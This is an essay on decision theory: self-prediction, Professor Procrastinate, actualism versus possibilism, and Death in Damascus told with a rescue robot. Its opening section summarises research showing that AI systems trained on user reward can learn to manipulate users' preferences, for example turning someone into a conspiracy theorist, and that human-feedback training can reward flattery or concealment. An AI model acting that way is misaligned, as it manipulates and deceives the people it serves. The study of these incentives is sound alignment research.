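
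### Software that changes what its users want

Designers of software face the same choice among standards when the software influences its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user named Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and help her order fast food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well, and Alice then ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

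Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The goal is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of possible "cognitive states" of the person, each with its own reward function R_θ. The transition function becomes

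T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action a can change both the state of the world, from s to s′, and the person's way of scoring it, from θ to θ′. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories and so turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob in his natural state wants the system never to do this, but as a conspiracy theorist he wants it always to do so. Like the philosopher who might become a fiddler, Bob would approve of either policy once it had shaped him. In another example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but as a poet he would dislike the life. This resembles the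 marriage case, except that a machine influences which life he leads.

Even if the designer records the person's preferences as part of the state, they still have to decide which reward function scores each step. Once they have decided, every possible course of events gets a single score, and the system can look for the policy with the best expected score. This removes the instability of the marriage case, but it creates an incentive to change the person's preferences if doing so would raise the score. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of assigning the scores and found a weakness in each.

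| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Favors changing people so that later steps score higher |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the person miserable |
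| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, with a ban on altering how preferences would naturally develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at the current step, with no regard for later steps | Reduces capability and can still favor manipulation |
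| Privileged reward | A single set that the designer considers correct | Requires a moral judgment about which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set that the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Four of these objectives resemble the remedies for the marriage case. Initial reward uses the person's present preferences and can lead to bad results for both men. Under this objective, if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system should keep him one and convert him back if he recovers. It should also push Derek into poetry, after which he scores his life at −10 per step. Privileged reward uses a standard that does not change with the person, but it can have the same effect on Derek if the designer privileges his ambition.

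ParetoUD permits a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then looks for an efficient policy among those that remain. This protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, because they score worse than doing nothing under his natural preferences. But it can also rule out help that scores worse than doing nothing under just one possible reward function, so a tutor or a therapy chatbot might be unable to do its job.

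Real-time reward is closest to Bykvist's own view, since it scores each moment by how the person feels about it then. It counts Derek's unhappiness as a poet against making him one, which seems right, but it gives a much worse answer for Bob. The first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100, because Bob still objects, and each later exposure scores 100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total is −100 after one step, zero after two and 100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead should therefore convert him. Bykvist could reply that his model assumes the preferences that count are rational, autonomous and authentic, and that Bob's new ones may not be. A designer would then need a test for authenticity, which the scores alone do not provide.

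Planning over fewer steps would protect Bob, but it creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's immediate engagement and then erodes trust in the recommendations. A system that considers only the next click does best by always showing it, while one that plans further ahead can avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. But longer horizons also make it worthwhile to influence a person slowly, or in ways that reduce reward at first. The paper proves a version of this for a simple class of models in which the person has two possible reward functions and the change between them is irreversible. If the average long-run score attainable after the change exceeds the best attainable without it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy under real-time reward changes the person.

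Carroll and colleagues argue that current training methods come close to some of these objectives. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks roughly follow real-time reward, because users click according to their preferences at the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, people compare outputs after reading them. This resembles final reward, so it can reward an answer that wins the reader over by flattery or hiding information. These matches depend on simplifications, and the examples show what a perfect optimizer would do under each objective, while real systems may only approximate that behavior.

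The examples also rely on the reader's sense that Bob's change is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose the assistant gives Bob exercises that he hates until he gets fit, but then he enjoys them and is glad the assistant persisted. The scores could be the same as in the conspiracy case. A designer who wants to allow the exercises and forbid the conspiracy theories needs to know more than the scores, such as whether Bob agreed in advance to have his preferences changed.

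## An agent that expects itself to fail later

Unlike the woman deciding whether to marry, Professor Procrastinate has a fixed standard to judge by, but he expects to fall short of it. In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) describe him as the best person to review a book. He has enough time, and nothing would prevent him from writing the review. But if he agrees to review it, he will keep putting it off, and the review will come very late or not at all. If he declines, someone less suitable will write one.

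| Course of action | Value |
|---|---|
| Accept and write the review | 10 |
| Decline | 6 |
| Accept and not write it | 0 |

Whether he should accept depends on what he would do next, which is his own free choice. Nobody else has to predict him.

### Two ways to value a first step

According to actualism, an agent should judge an option by what would in fact happen if they took it. If Procrastinate accepted, he would not write the review, so accepting is worth 0 and he should decline. According to possibilism, an agent should take the first step of the best course of action open to them. Procrastinate's best course is to accept and write, so he should accept. Both sides agree that he can write the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains that they disagree about which of the things he can do count as options in determining what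 he ought to do.

The main objection to possibilism is that it can recommend the step that leads to the worst result. Under possibilism, what Procrastinate would do after accepting doesn't matter, so he should still accept even if a missing review were worth −1,000. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline given that he won't write. This explains why declining seems sensible, but the two obligations require opposite answers to the same invitation.

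A friend who knew the professor's habits would surely advise him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman replied that advisers must also do the best they can, which sometimes means giving false advice. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left. This reply is less convincing when the professor is his own adviser, because he cannot easily trick himself into doing the right thing.

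Christopher Woodard pressed the objection with a case about self-interest. Smith would enjoy a trip, but he is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if he bought a ticket. It is hard to believe he should buy one anyway. Michael Zimmerman answered that both cases depend on what the agent controls, and Smith controls whether he boards. That makes possibilism consistent, but Smith would still waste his money if he bought the ticket.

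Actualism has the opposite fault, since it lets people escape duties through their own failings. A diligent colleague with the same invitation would have to accept and do the work, while Procrastinate may decline because he is unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill nobody tomorrow if he kills one person today, but will kill ten tomorrow if he doesn't. Actualism implies that he should kill someone today, even though he could refrain on both days.

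Jackson and Pargetter reply that what someone ought to do depends on which set of options we ask about. Out of accepting and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. Out of the three complete courses in the table, he ought to accept and write. So he still fails in an obligation if he declines. The price is a principle that many people find obvious, that someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A. (This is the converse of agglomeration.)

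Jackson and Pargetter hold that no ethical theory should make it impossible for people to do everything they ought, and on their view he can meet both obligations. If he accepted and wrote, it would be false that accepting leads to no review, so he would have had no obligation to decline. In the notation used for the flood, c(accept and write) includes the fact that he writes after accepting, and given that fact V approves of accepting. The theory is therefore satisfiable but not invariant, because whether he ought to decline depends on what he does.

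This reply doesn't tell him which obligation to act on. It also produces odd obligations when we group alternatives together. Suppose a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and would kill someone if he did not gamble. If we consider only gambling and not gambling, the reply implies that he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. Jackson and Pargetter can add that he ought to go to work when we consider all three options.

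Possibilism can also be too lenient. In a case by Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Andy could play video games or read Peter Singer tonight, and either way he could give money to charity tomorrow. Playing and then giving would be as good as reading and then giving, so under possibilism he may play. But Andy is apathetic and will give only if he has read Singer first, so under actualism he should read.

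### What the agent can secure now

Several philosophers have looked for a middle position by asking which later acts the agent can secure at the time of choosing. Holly Smith, who gave the original version of the Procrastinate case in 1978, began with choices made at a single moment. A driver in a tunnel is about to change lanes without accelerating. If she is going to change lanes, she should accelerate, because that disrupts traffic less. But if she isn't going to accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates in her own lane and hits the truck in front. Smith concluded that we should not hold fixed what an agent is freely doing at the moment of choice. The driver should compare combinations of acts, and the best one is to stay in her lane without accelerating.

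Smith extended this to later acts. On her account, a course of action is an option now only if the agent would carry it out given a present desire to do so. Suppose Procrastinate is inclined to accept and let the editor down, but would write the review if he sincerely resolved today to do so. Then accepting and writing is an option, and he ought to choose it. A simple actualist would tell him to decline, because if he accepted, he would in fact intend to let the editor down. But if no resolution he could make today would last until the book arrives, he can secure only 6 by declining or 0 by accepting, so he should decline.

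Douglas Portmore's version, called securitism, adds a condition on the attitudes the agent would need. If a man could make himself eat a healthy dinner only by irrationally believing his life depended on it, the dinner does not count as something he can secure. Securitism also explains why Procrastinate's duty can change with time. If he accepts anyway and the book is on his desk, he can write the review by deciding to, so he now ought to write it.

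Jacob Ross objected to this shift using a case with higher stakes. Sally has a good character now, but kidnappers will corrupt it, and the best future she can secure today includes her killing one person in five years. Securitism permits the killing today as part of her plan, but forbids it when the time comes, when she will be able to refrain. Ross proposed that Sally ought now to be someone who, at every later time, does the best she can secure at that time. This avoids approving of the murder, but gives Sally little help in choosing what to do today.

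Hybrid views keep both verdicts and rank them. Michael McKinsey held that an agent has a primary obligation to take the best course and, if they won't take it, a secondary obligation to take the next best, and so on down to what they actually do. If Procrastinate accepts and writes, he has met his only obligation. If he declines, he breaks the primary obligation but meets the secondary one. If he accepts but doesn't write, he breaks both. This ranking seems right as a judgment of his conduct, and it answers the complaint that actualism excuses him. But to use it in choosing, he has to know whether he will write, and some philosophers think he should not treat this as something to find out.

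### Whether predicting oneself is bad faith

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić says we commit "epistemic evasion" when we settle whether we will do something that is up to us by looking at evidence of what we would do if we decided to do it, instead of considering the reasons for and against it. He sees this as a failure to take responsibility, and draws on Jean-Paul Sartre's account of bad faith, in which people deceive themselves about their own freedom.

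In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe someone who wants to run a marathon. She has an 80 per cent chance of winning a starting place in a lottery and, judging by the evidence, an 80 per cent chance of running if she wins one. A bookmaker would treat the two chances alike. She can sensibly decide to run if she wins a place, but deciding to run if she runs makes no sense. Nor can she coherently conclude, "I will run, though there is a 20 per cent chance that I won't."

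Marušić and Schwenkler think the runner should use the evidence to judge how difficult the race will be, whether running is worth the effort, and how best to prepare. A sprained ankle on the day would give her a reason to stay at home, but merely not feeling like running would not. On this view, Procrastinate may decline because writing would be too draining, but not because he won't write anyway.

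Marušić allows a gambler to avoid casinos because he would probably gamble there. The gambler has already decided not to gamble, and the evidence helps him choose how to carry out that decision. It is unclear whether Procrastinate's case is similar. By declining, he avoids a situation in which he would behave badly, but he also gives up what he has most reason to do.

White argues that predicting your own behavior need not be evasive. Suppose you expect to say something cruel if you phone your mother on Mother's Day, so you email her instead. You admit that no resolution you make before the call will settle how you speak to her, but you can still accept full responsibility for whatever you would say. White agrees with Marušić that something is wrong when people cannot rely on their own resolutions, but he thinks the fault is in the agent, who then has to deal with it.

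White also answers the worry that such predictions make good reasons irrelevant. A criminal outside a police station may expect to walk out again without confessing, but confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway. The same calculation applies to the review. If Procrastinate has a probability q of writing it, accepting has an expected value of 10q, so he should accept if q is above 0.6.

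White thinks this calculation permits too much. For example, Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he does it now, when it will make him popular. White proposes a rule against opportunism, under which a benefit that agents would have to give up if they could trust themselves cannot help justify the second-best option. Suppose 2 of the 6 points for declining come from the fee for another job, which Procrastinate could take only if he turned down the review. At q = 0.5, the full calculation favors declining by 6 to 5. White's rule excludes the fee's 2 points, so accepting wins by 5 to 4.

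Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, object that a harmless benefit like this should count. In their example, a billionaire will give a fortune to charity if you complete a marathon, but you would probably drop out of training, and registering would make you miss your child's piano recital. Even if you ought to accept the offer, they find it incredible that the recital gives you no reason to decline. They also argue from parity against both White and Marušić, an earlier co-author of Schwenkler's. If a friend asks you whom to hire, you should mention that a candidate tends to drop out, so it would be strange to ignore the same tendency in yourself.

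They explain Pierre's mistake with a distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Reasons identify something good or bad that an act would bring about or avoid. *Logoi*, such as rules, rights and promises, limit what one may consider. Pierre should not weigh the advantages of betrayal, just as a chess player who has moved her king does not weigh the advantages of castling. Procrastinate has no such constraint before he replies, so he may consider his record. Once he has promised the review, he must not drop it for a more interesting project that he is more likely to finish.

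Schwenkler and Bierson call this a moderate actualism. In Smith's version of the case, a graduate student in the professor's own department asks for comments on a paper. Schwenkler and Bierson suggest that the professor's position may oblige him to say yes and to arrange at once for someone to hold him to it. They allow exceptions even to promises. For example, a gambling addict who has promised to attend a party may back out when he learns that it will be in a casino. Their account therefore also needs a way to decide which dangers are serious enough to release someone from a promise.

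Hieronymi argues that Procrastinate cannot count on himself because what he predicts he will do differs from what he would have himself do. Prediction itself is not the problem. Someone can be certain that they will marry their partner and still have to make the decision, because the outcome depends on a decision of which they are also certain. Nor does uncertainty leave an outcome open to decision, since a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient decides.

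Hieronymi reserves the charge of bad faith for two kinds of pretense: pretending that a prediction settles the matter without any decision, and treating today's decision as if it would hold without further effort. Procrastinate is guilty of neither if he declines because he knows his habits. In her view, it would be irresponsible for him simply to resolve harder. A side bet that gave him a stronger incentive to finish would be better, and if he can find no such device, he should decline. This diagnosis seems the most useful because it focuses on what he can do about the later choice.

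### A program that forecasts its own later step

People forecast their own behavior mostly from experience. A program can also read or run the routine that will make its later choice. If that routine has the same aims and information as the one it is using now, forecasting the choice amounts to making it early. Both routines favor writing, so the program accepts and gets 10.

A person can put off a task while still thinking it best, but a program that always takes the highest-scoring option cannot. If such a program forecasts that it won't write, its later routine must differ from its earlier one. Suppose the later routine subtracts 12 points for any work due immediately, but the earlier one doesn't. When the book arrives, writing scores 10 − 12 = −2 and not writing scores 0, so the program does nothing. The table shows how three planners would score by the earlier routine's values.

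| Planner | Treatment of the later choice | First step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Assumes the best later choice | Accept | 0 |
| Fixed | Takes the forecast as given | Decline | 6 |
| Binding | Changes the later choice | Accept and bind | 10, less the cost of binding |

The fixed planner works backwards. It finds that the later routine won't write, so it gives accepting a value of 0 and declines. This procedure implements actualism, and declining is the best the program can do if it can't influence the later routine. The binding planner can also replace the later routine with an instruction to write, which is worth doing if the penalty is less than 4 points.

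A deposit can have the same effect without any change to the code. If the program will lose a deposit of 3 points by not writing, the later routine compares −2 with −3 and writes. The program gets its deposit back, so the result is the full 10. A deposit of 1 would be worse than none, because the later routine would still not write and the program would also lose the point.

Once binding is available, actualism and securitism both recommend it whenever it lowers the outcome's value by less than 4. Possibilism does not recommend it if it lowers the value at all, since writing without binding is then worth more. Under possibilism, the program should accept without binding itself, and the result is 0. In *Does Ought Imply Ought Ought?*, Immerman considers a principle that would correct this: if you have an obligation, you ought to ensure that you fulfil it. For example, someone who ought to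 walk the dog and is likely to forget should set an alarm.

Marušić's charge also becomes easier to assess. If the program could rewrite its later routine without losing anything, but treats the forecast as fixed, it takes as given something that is up to it and accepts 6 when 10 is available. If it cannot change the routine, planning around the forecast is the only sensible option. It is often unclear which case applies to a person, but a program's designer can check whether the first routine has permission to change the second, or whether the second reads a plan that the first has stored.

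The case is harder if the later routine uses the forecast. Suppose the program reserves time for the review only if it forecasts that it will write, and writes only if it has reserved the time. Either forecast, "I will write" or "I won't," would then be correct. A naive version would loop like the program at Buridan's bridge. A version that tests each forecast in turn would find both consistent, compare 10 with 6, reserve the time and accept. One that relies only on a record of past failures would keep declining and never learn that it could have written.

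Binding has a disadvantage when circumstances can change. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an emergency in which writing the review would be worth −20. A program that has replaced its later routine with an unconditional instruction to write can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, so it would do better to decline. With a deposit of 3, the later routine still writes in normal conditions but gives up the deposit in an emergency, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−3) = 7.4. The deposit outweighs reluctance but not a serious reason, much as Marušić and Schwenkler's runner should ignore a wish to stay in bed but stop for a sprained ankle. A deposit above 32 would remove this advantage, because the later routine would write even in the emergency.

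## A rescuer whose choice an attacker predicts

Professor Procrastinate expected not to write the review, which gave him a steady reason to decline it. An agent may have no such reason when someone else predicts its choice and wants it to fail. Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave the standard example in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*.

### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew they were to meet in Aleppo. *Death in Damascus*, a page of notes on the case, traces the story to Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, which John O'Hara quoted at the front of his novel *Appointment in Samarra* (1934).

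Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death decides where to go. Death follows an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks before. The man will die if and only if the book lists the city where he will be tomorrow. He cannot change the entry, but staying in Damascus would be strong evidence that the book lists Damascus, and going to Aleppo that it lists Aleppo. So whichever city he expects to be in looks like the dangerous one.

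### A robot and two shelters

In an invented rescue version of the dilemma, a robot must send 100 people to the East or West shelter. An attacker whose predictions are right 90 per cent of the time has already predicted which shelter the robot will choose and is about to destroy that shelter. The people will die if they are in it and live if they are in the other one.

Let q be the robot's credence (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that it will choose East. The probability that the attacker has targeted East is then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. Under CDT, the expected numbers of survivors are

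U(East) = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8q) = 90 − 80q

U(West) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = 10 + 80q.

Once the robot is sure that it will choose East, q is 1, and it can expect 10 survivors if it chooses East and 90 if it chooses West. If it is sure that it will choose West, the numbers are reversed. Both decisions are self-frustrating, as they were in the case of the flood official and her buses.

A robot that calculates only once will choose for a bad reason. Suppose it chose East in seven of its last ten drills, so it starts with q at 0.7. East is then worth 34 and West 66, so it chooses West. *Tournament Decision Theory*, a paper on decisions of this kind, reports an objection from Joyce. A lazy man who expects to stay in Aleppo should not treat his laziness as grounds for going to Damascus, because he can refute that evidence by choosing otherwise. By the same reasoning, the robot should not treat its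 drills as grounds for going west.

Arbital's *Death in Damascus*, an online encyclopedia article, adds that an agent who never updates its expectations while deciding can lose money for nothing. In a related problem, the agent buys a ticket, predictably concludes that it is worthless, and sells it back for a cent, losing 99 cents. One repair is to let the agent notice its first impulse, update, and reconsider until its choice is stable. In the Death in Damascus problem, however, no definite choice is stable, so the agent reconsiders forever.

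Under EDT, the shelters tie at 10 survivors each, because choosing either one makes it 90 per cent likely that the attacker has targeted it. FDT gives the same result if the attacker made the prediction by modelling the robot's decision procedure.

### Hare and Hedden's objection

The robot's problem comes from the q in its formulas. Because of q, CDT's verdict depends on what the robot believes it will do, so CDT implies what Hare and Hedden call Decision Dependence. EDT does not imply Decision Dependence in the robot's case, because EDT uses only the probability of each target given each choice, and these probabilities stay the same however confident the robot is of going east.

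Other theories share this feature with CDT. Suppose parents ought to give special weight to the good of their own children, and someone is deciding which of two children to adopt. She should judge her options by how they affect whichever child she expects to adopt. Theories that tell people to satisfy their future desires work in the same way, as in the marriage case.

Hare and Hedden argue against such theories with a case called Three Crates. A perfectly reliable demon has predicted which of three crates the agent will take and filled them accordingly.

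| | Demon predicted A | Demon predicted B | Demon predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take B | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |
| Take C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If an agent who follows CDT expects to take A, she will believe that B would pay one more. If she expects to take B, she will believe that C would pay one more. If she expects to take C, she will believe that all three crates are empty, so she has no reason to change. Hare and Hedden therefore argue that C, which pays nothing, is the only crate that CDT permits a self-aware, rational agent to take. They find this implausible because anyone who takes A gets 1,000.

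A defender of CDT can reply that the person who takes A was lucky in what the demon predicted, and could still have had one more unit. This explains what is wrong with A but gives much less support to C, because C beats B only if the demon predicted B, and the agent no longer believes the demon did so once she has moved on to C.

Hare and Hedden also use cases with this structure against the theories about children and future desires. In a made-up case of this kind, a woman can adopt Ann, Ben or Cal. If she adopts Ann, Ann will have a very good life, but Ann would do slightly better if the woman adopted Ben and the neighbors took Ann. Ben would do slightly better if she adopted Cal than if she adopted him. Cal's life will be the same whatever she does. If she must judge by the good of whichever child she expects to adopt, the only stable decision is to adopt Cal, even though Ann then has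 a miserable life. This looks like a stronger objection than the original, because the woman's choice causes Ann's misery, with no demon involved.

Some defenders of CDT accept Decision Dependence. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, relies on it to answer Adam Elga's argument that CDT cannot handle bets about deterministic laws of nature.

### Decisions that fail their own test

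The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test called ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best when we suppose that the agent has finally decided on it. This applies the idea of a stable decision to expected value. Neither shelter passes, because if we suppose that the robot has decided on one, the other leads by 90 to 10.

Under a strict version of the test, an option must be ratifiable to be permissible, so the robot may not choose either shelter and has no rational option. That describes its position fairly, since whichever shelter it chooses, it will have good reason to think the other better. But the 100 people still need a shelter, so the robot's program needs a fallback for when no option is permissible, and the attacker can predict that fallback as easily as any other choice.

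Under a more lenient version, when no option is ratifiable, the agent may do anything it could otherwise do. This lets the robot act, but how bad the options are no longer matters. If East were a strong concrete shelter and West a tent, and neither was ratifiable, the robot would still be allowed to choose the tent.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, counts ratification among several attempts to make EDT agree with CDT. Another relies on "tickles", inclinations that an agent can notice in itself before it acts. Suppose the attacker looked only at which way the robot was leaning at noon, and the robot has a record of that leaning. If it was leaning east, the attacker will destroy East whatever the robot does now, so EDT also recommends West. However, a robot that reasons like this will regularly act against its noon leaning, and an attacker who predicts such robots correctly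 90 per cent of the time must have allowed for that. The robot gains an advantage only if it knows something about itself that the attacker missed. Khan also discusses a more recent attempt by Simon Huttegger to reconcile the two theories, in which an agent's expectations change as it deliberates.

### Letting expectations settle

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce describe deliberation as a process in which an agent can revise its expectations before acting. The robot starts with some credence q that it will go east, calculates the value of each shelter, shifts q towards the better one, and then calculates again. Suppose that in each round it raises q by 1/320 of East's lead in expected survivors, or lowers q by 1/320 of West's lead if West is ahead.

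| Round | q | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 26 | 74 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 38 | 62 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 44 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.5375 | 47 | 53 |

Each round halves the distance to 0.5, where both shelters are worth 50 and the robot has no reason to shift further. If the robot took larger steps, adding or subtracting 1/80 of the lead, it would go from 0.8 to 0.2 and back forever.

This process removes the arbitrary influence of the starting credence, since a robot that starts at 0.2 also ends up at 0.5. But the robot still has to send 100 people somewhere, and at 0.5 it has no more reason to choose East than West. As *Tournament Decision Theory* points out, the equilibrium is only a state of belief, not a decision to randomize, because the agent may be unable to randomize or may have to pay to do so. Joyce can answer with David Velleman's theory that deciding is forming a certain kind of self-fulfilling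 belief about what one will do, which would make an evenly divided belief a kind of decision too. Even if that is right, the robot still has to send the convoy to one shelter or the other.

The figure of 50 survivors is also misleading, because the robot can expect 50 only while it doesn't know which way it will go. If it goes east, the attacker will have predicted this nine times out of ten, so on average 10 people survive. The same is true if it goes west.

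A program may be able to work out how it will break the tie. Suppose the robot's code breaks ties in alphabetical order. If the robot knows this, then once it reaches the equilibrium it can infer that it will choose East, which raises q to 1 and makes West better. So the equilibrium is stable only if the robot cannot foresee how it will break the tie. If the attacker can foresee this but the robot can't, the robot's belief that 50 people will survive is badly wrong.

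### When going west costs ten lives

Now suppose that if the convoy went west, it would block the only road to a hospital, and ten patients on their way there would die whichever shelter the attacker destroyed. These patients are not among the 100. Counting each of their deaths as −1 gives these results.

| | Attacker destroys East | Attacker destroys West |
|---|---|---|
| Send people east | 0 | 100 |
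| Send people west | 90 | −10 |

Under CDT, East is still worth 90 − 80q, but West is now worth only 80q. The two are equal when 160q = 90, so the robot is indifferent when q, its credence in East, is 0.5625. Each option is then worth an expected 45 lives. Under EDT, East is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and West is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0, so EDT recommends East.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| CDT, calculated once | East if q starts below 0.5625, West if above |
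| Strict ratifiability | Neither shelter |
| Lenient ratifiability | Either shelter |
| Deliberation to equilibrium | No preference, with q at 0.5625 |
| EDT | East |

Andy Egan pressed a similar case against CDT in 2007. In one version the man's friends and family live in Aleppo, so if he has to die, he would much rather die there. It seems equally obvious that he should stay in Aleppo and that the robot should go east. A defender of the equilibrium can say that the robot has already taken the ten patients into account. When its credence that it will go east is 0.5625, it thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the attacker has targeted East, and this extra danger exactly offsets the patients' deaths. But then the ten lives only make the robot a little more confident that it will go east, without giving it any reason to go there.

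The robot can reach the better answer without adopting EDT by comparing regrets. If it decides on East, it will expect 10 survivors there and a net 80 from going west, a shortfall of 70. If it decides on West, it will expect 0 there and 90 from going east, a shortfall of 90. It will regret either decision, but East less. *Tournament Decision Theory* starts from this comparison, which values options causally but does not use q.

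The regret rule has drawbacks too. Suppose a predictor put $10,000 in box A if he expected someone to choose it. If he expected her to choose box B, he put $1,000 in that box and deposited $1 million in her bank account yesterday. The rule favors A, because someone who takes A is $10,000 better off than if she had taken B, while someone who takes B is only $1,000 better off than if she had taken A. EDT favors B, because people who take it are usually millionaires. A causalist will be happy with choosing A, but most people would probably want to think about it longer.

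The rule is also hard to extend to more than two options. Adding up each option's value from every point of view works for two, but adding a hopeless third option can reverse the result. In one of the paper's cases, the man can also go to Babylon, where Death's brother will certainly torture and kill him. Death takes a holiday in Aleppo if he predicts that the man will go to Babylon. Including this possibility gives Damascus a total of 2,000 and Aleppo 1,300, although Aleppo was better when those were the only two cities. The paper proposes a tournament that compares options in pairs and uses all the results to determine which are permissible. Aleppo beats both other cities, so the man should stay there.

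In Three Crates, however, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so the tournament permits all three. This is less extreme than permitting only C, but it still lets an agent end up with nothing. A beats C by 1,000, while B beats A and C beats B by only 1, but the tournament counts only which option wins, not by how much.

### Predicting a choice and making it

Several of these answers need q, but if Levi is right that deliberation crowds out prediction, the robot has no such credence while it deliberates. One argument for his view is that people's credences should show in the bets they would accept. If someone offers the robot good odds on East, it can win by going east, so its bet shows what it means to do and little about what it expected. Alan Hájek has argued against Levi's view. If Levi is right, CDT may have nothing to recommend to the robot. EDT fares better if the robot can know how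 likely an attack on East would be if it went east, without having any credence that it will go there. Some accounts of conditional probability rule this out, but Wolfgang Spohn has suggested a way to allow it.

Hieronymi argues that a deliberating agent can predict its own decision. In one of her examples, a woman pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 each morning. One cold day she decides to stay on the couch, but she remains confident that the neuroscientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go, and she goes. Her confidence didn't prevent her from making the decision. Hieronymi therefore rejects the common idea that prediction and decision belong to separate "standpoints".

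So the robot can be almost sure that it will go east and still have the decision to make. But its prediction conflicts with its reasons, whereas Hieronymi finds that the two agree in ordinary cases. For example, a woman may be certain that she will adopt a child because a friend who knows her well has told her so. Her confidence is then confirmed as she comes to see the reasons for adopting. The robot's confidence that it will go east is itself the reason to go west. Procrastinate's prediction also conflicts with his reasons, but only because his will is weak, while perfect self-control would not help the robot.

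White begins his discussion of self-prediction with a friend who has come into money. When asked what he will do with it, the friend says he will probably gamble it away. The reply is odd because he was asked for a decision and gave a forecast. A robot that finishes deliberating and reports a 56 per cent chance of choosing East has done the same. Procrastinate could use a side bet to change his forecast, but the robot's best strategy may be to make itself harder to predict.

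### Leaving the choice to a coin

Arif Ahmed added a coin to the story in 2014. In Lu's retelling in *On Dicing with Death*, a merchant offers the man the result of a fair coin toss for a small fee. The man can then go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Death can predict whether he will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land.

Suppose the robot can use such a coin in the symmetric case, but setting it up takes a few minutes, during which one injured person elsewhere dies. Whichever shelter the attacker targets, the coin sends the people to the other one half the time, so its expected value is 50 − 1 = 49. Under EDT, the coin is therefore better than either shelter, each of which has an expected value of 10. Under CDT, the coin is never the best option. If p is the probability that the attacker targeted East, going east is worth 100(1 − p) and going west is worth 100p.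 At least one of these is always 50 or more, which is higher than 49. The coin is not ratifiable either, since a robot that has decided to use it would do better by picking a shelter and saving the injured person.

Ahmed took this as a counterexample to CDT, and it is a convincing one. Soares and Levinstein agree and trace the fault to the list of possible situations used in CDT, which they say leaves out how the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. *Frustration and Delay* describes another apparent failure, in which an agent can take one of two boxes now, or accept $1,000 and choose between them in five minutes. One box holds $1 million, and a brain scan has already determined which box the agent will take. An agent who follows CDT turns down the $1,000 and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer.

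Lu defends CDT by questioning the story. If Death can foresee what people will do, someone must explain why he can't foresee a coin toss, and given that explanation, it is less clear that the man should pay for the toss. It is fair to ask for this explanation when the predictor is supernatural. But the robot's attacker can predict the robot's choices and not its coin if the attacker has a copy of the robot's software and no way to measure the physical noise that drives the coin.

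In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon explores whether risk-averse causalists can avoid some of these problems. Solomon grants that risk aversion is not a complete answer and calls the right response to pure instability an open problem. Risk aversion would not lead the robot to choose the coin. When the attacker is equally likely to have targeted either shelter, going east gives an even chance of saving 100 people or none, while the coin gives an even chance of 99 or −1, which is no safer and slightly worse.

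CDT gives a better answer before the attacker has inspected the robot. An engineer who follows CDT will then install the coin and make the robot use it, because this changes what the attacker can predict. The disagreement is over what the robot should do after the attacker has made the prediction, if nobody has bound the robot in advance.

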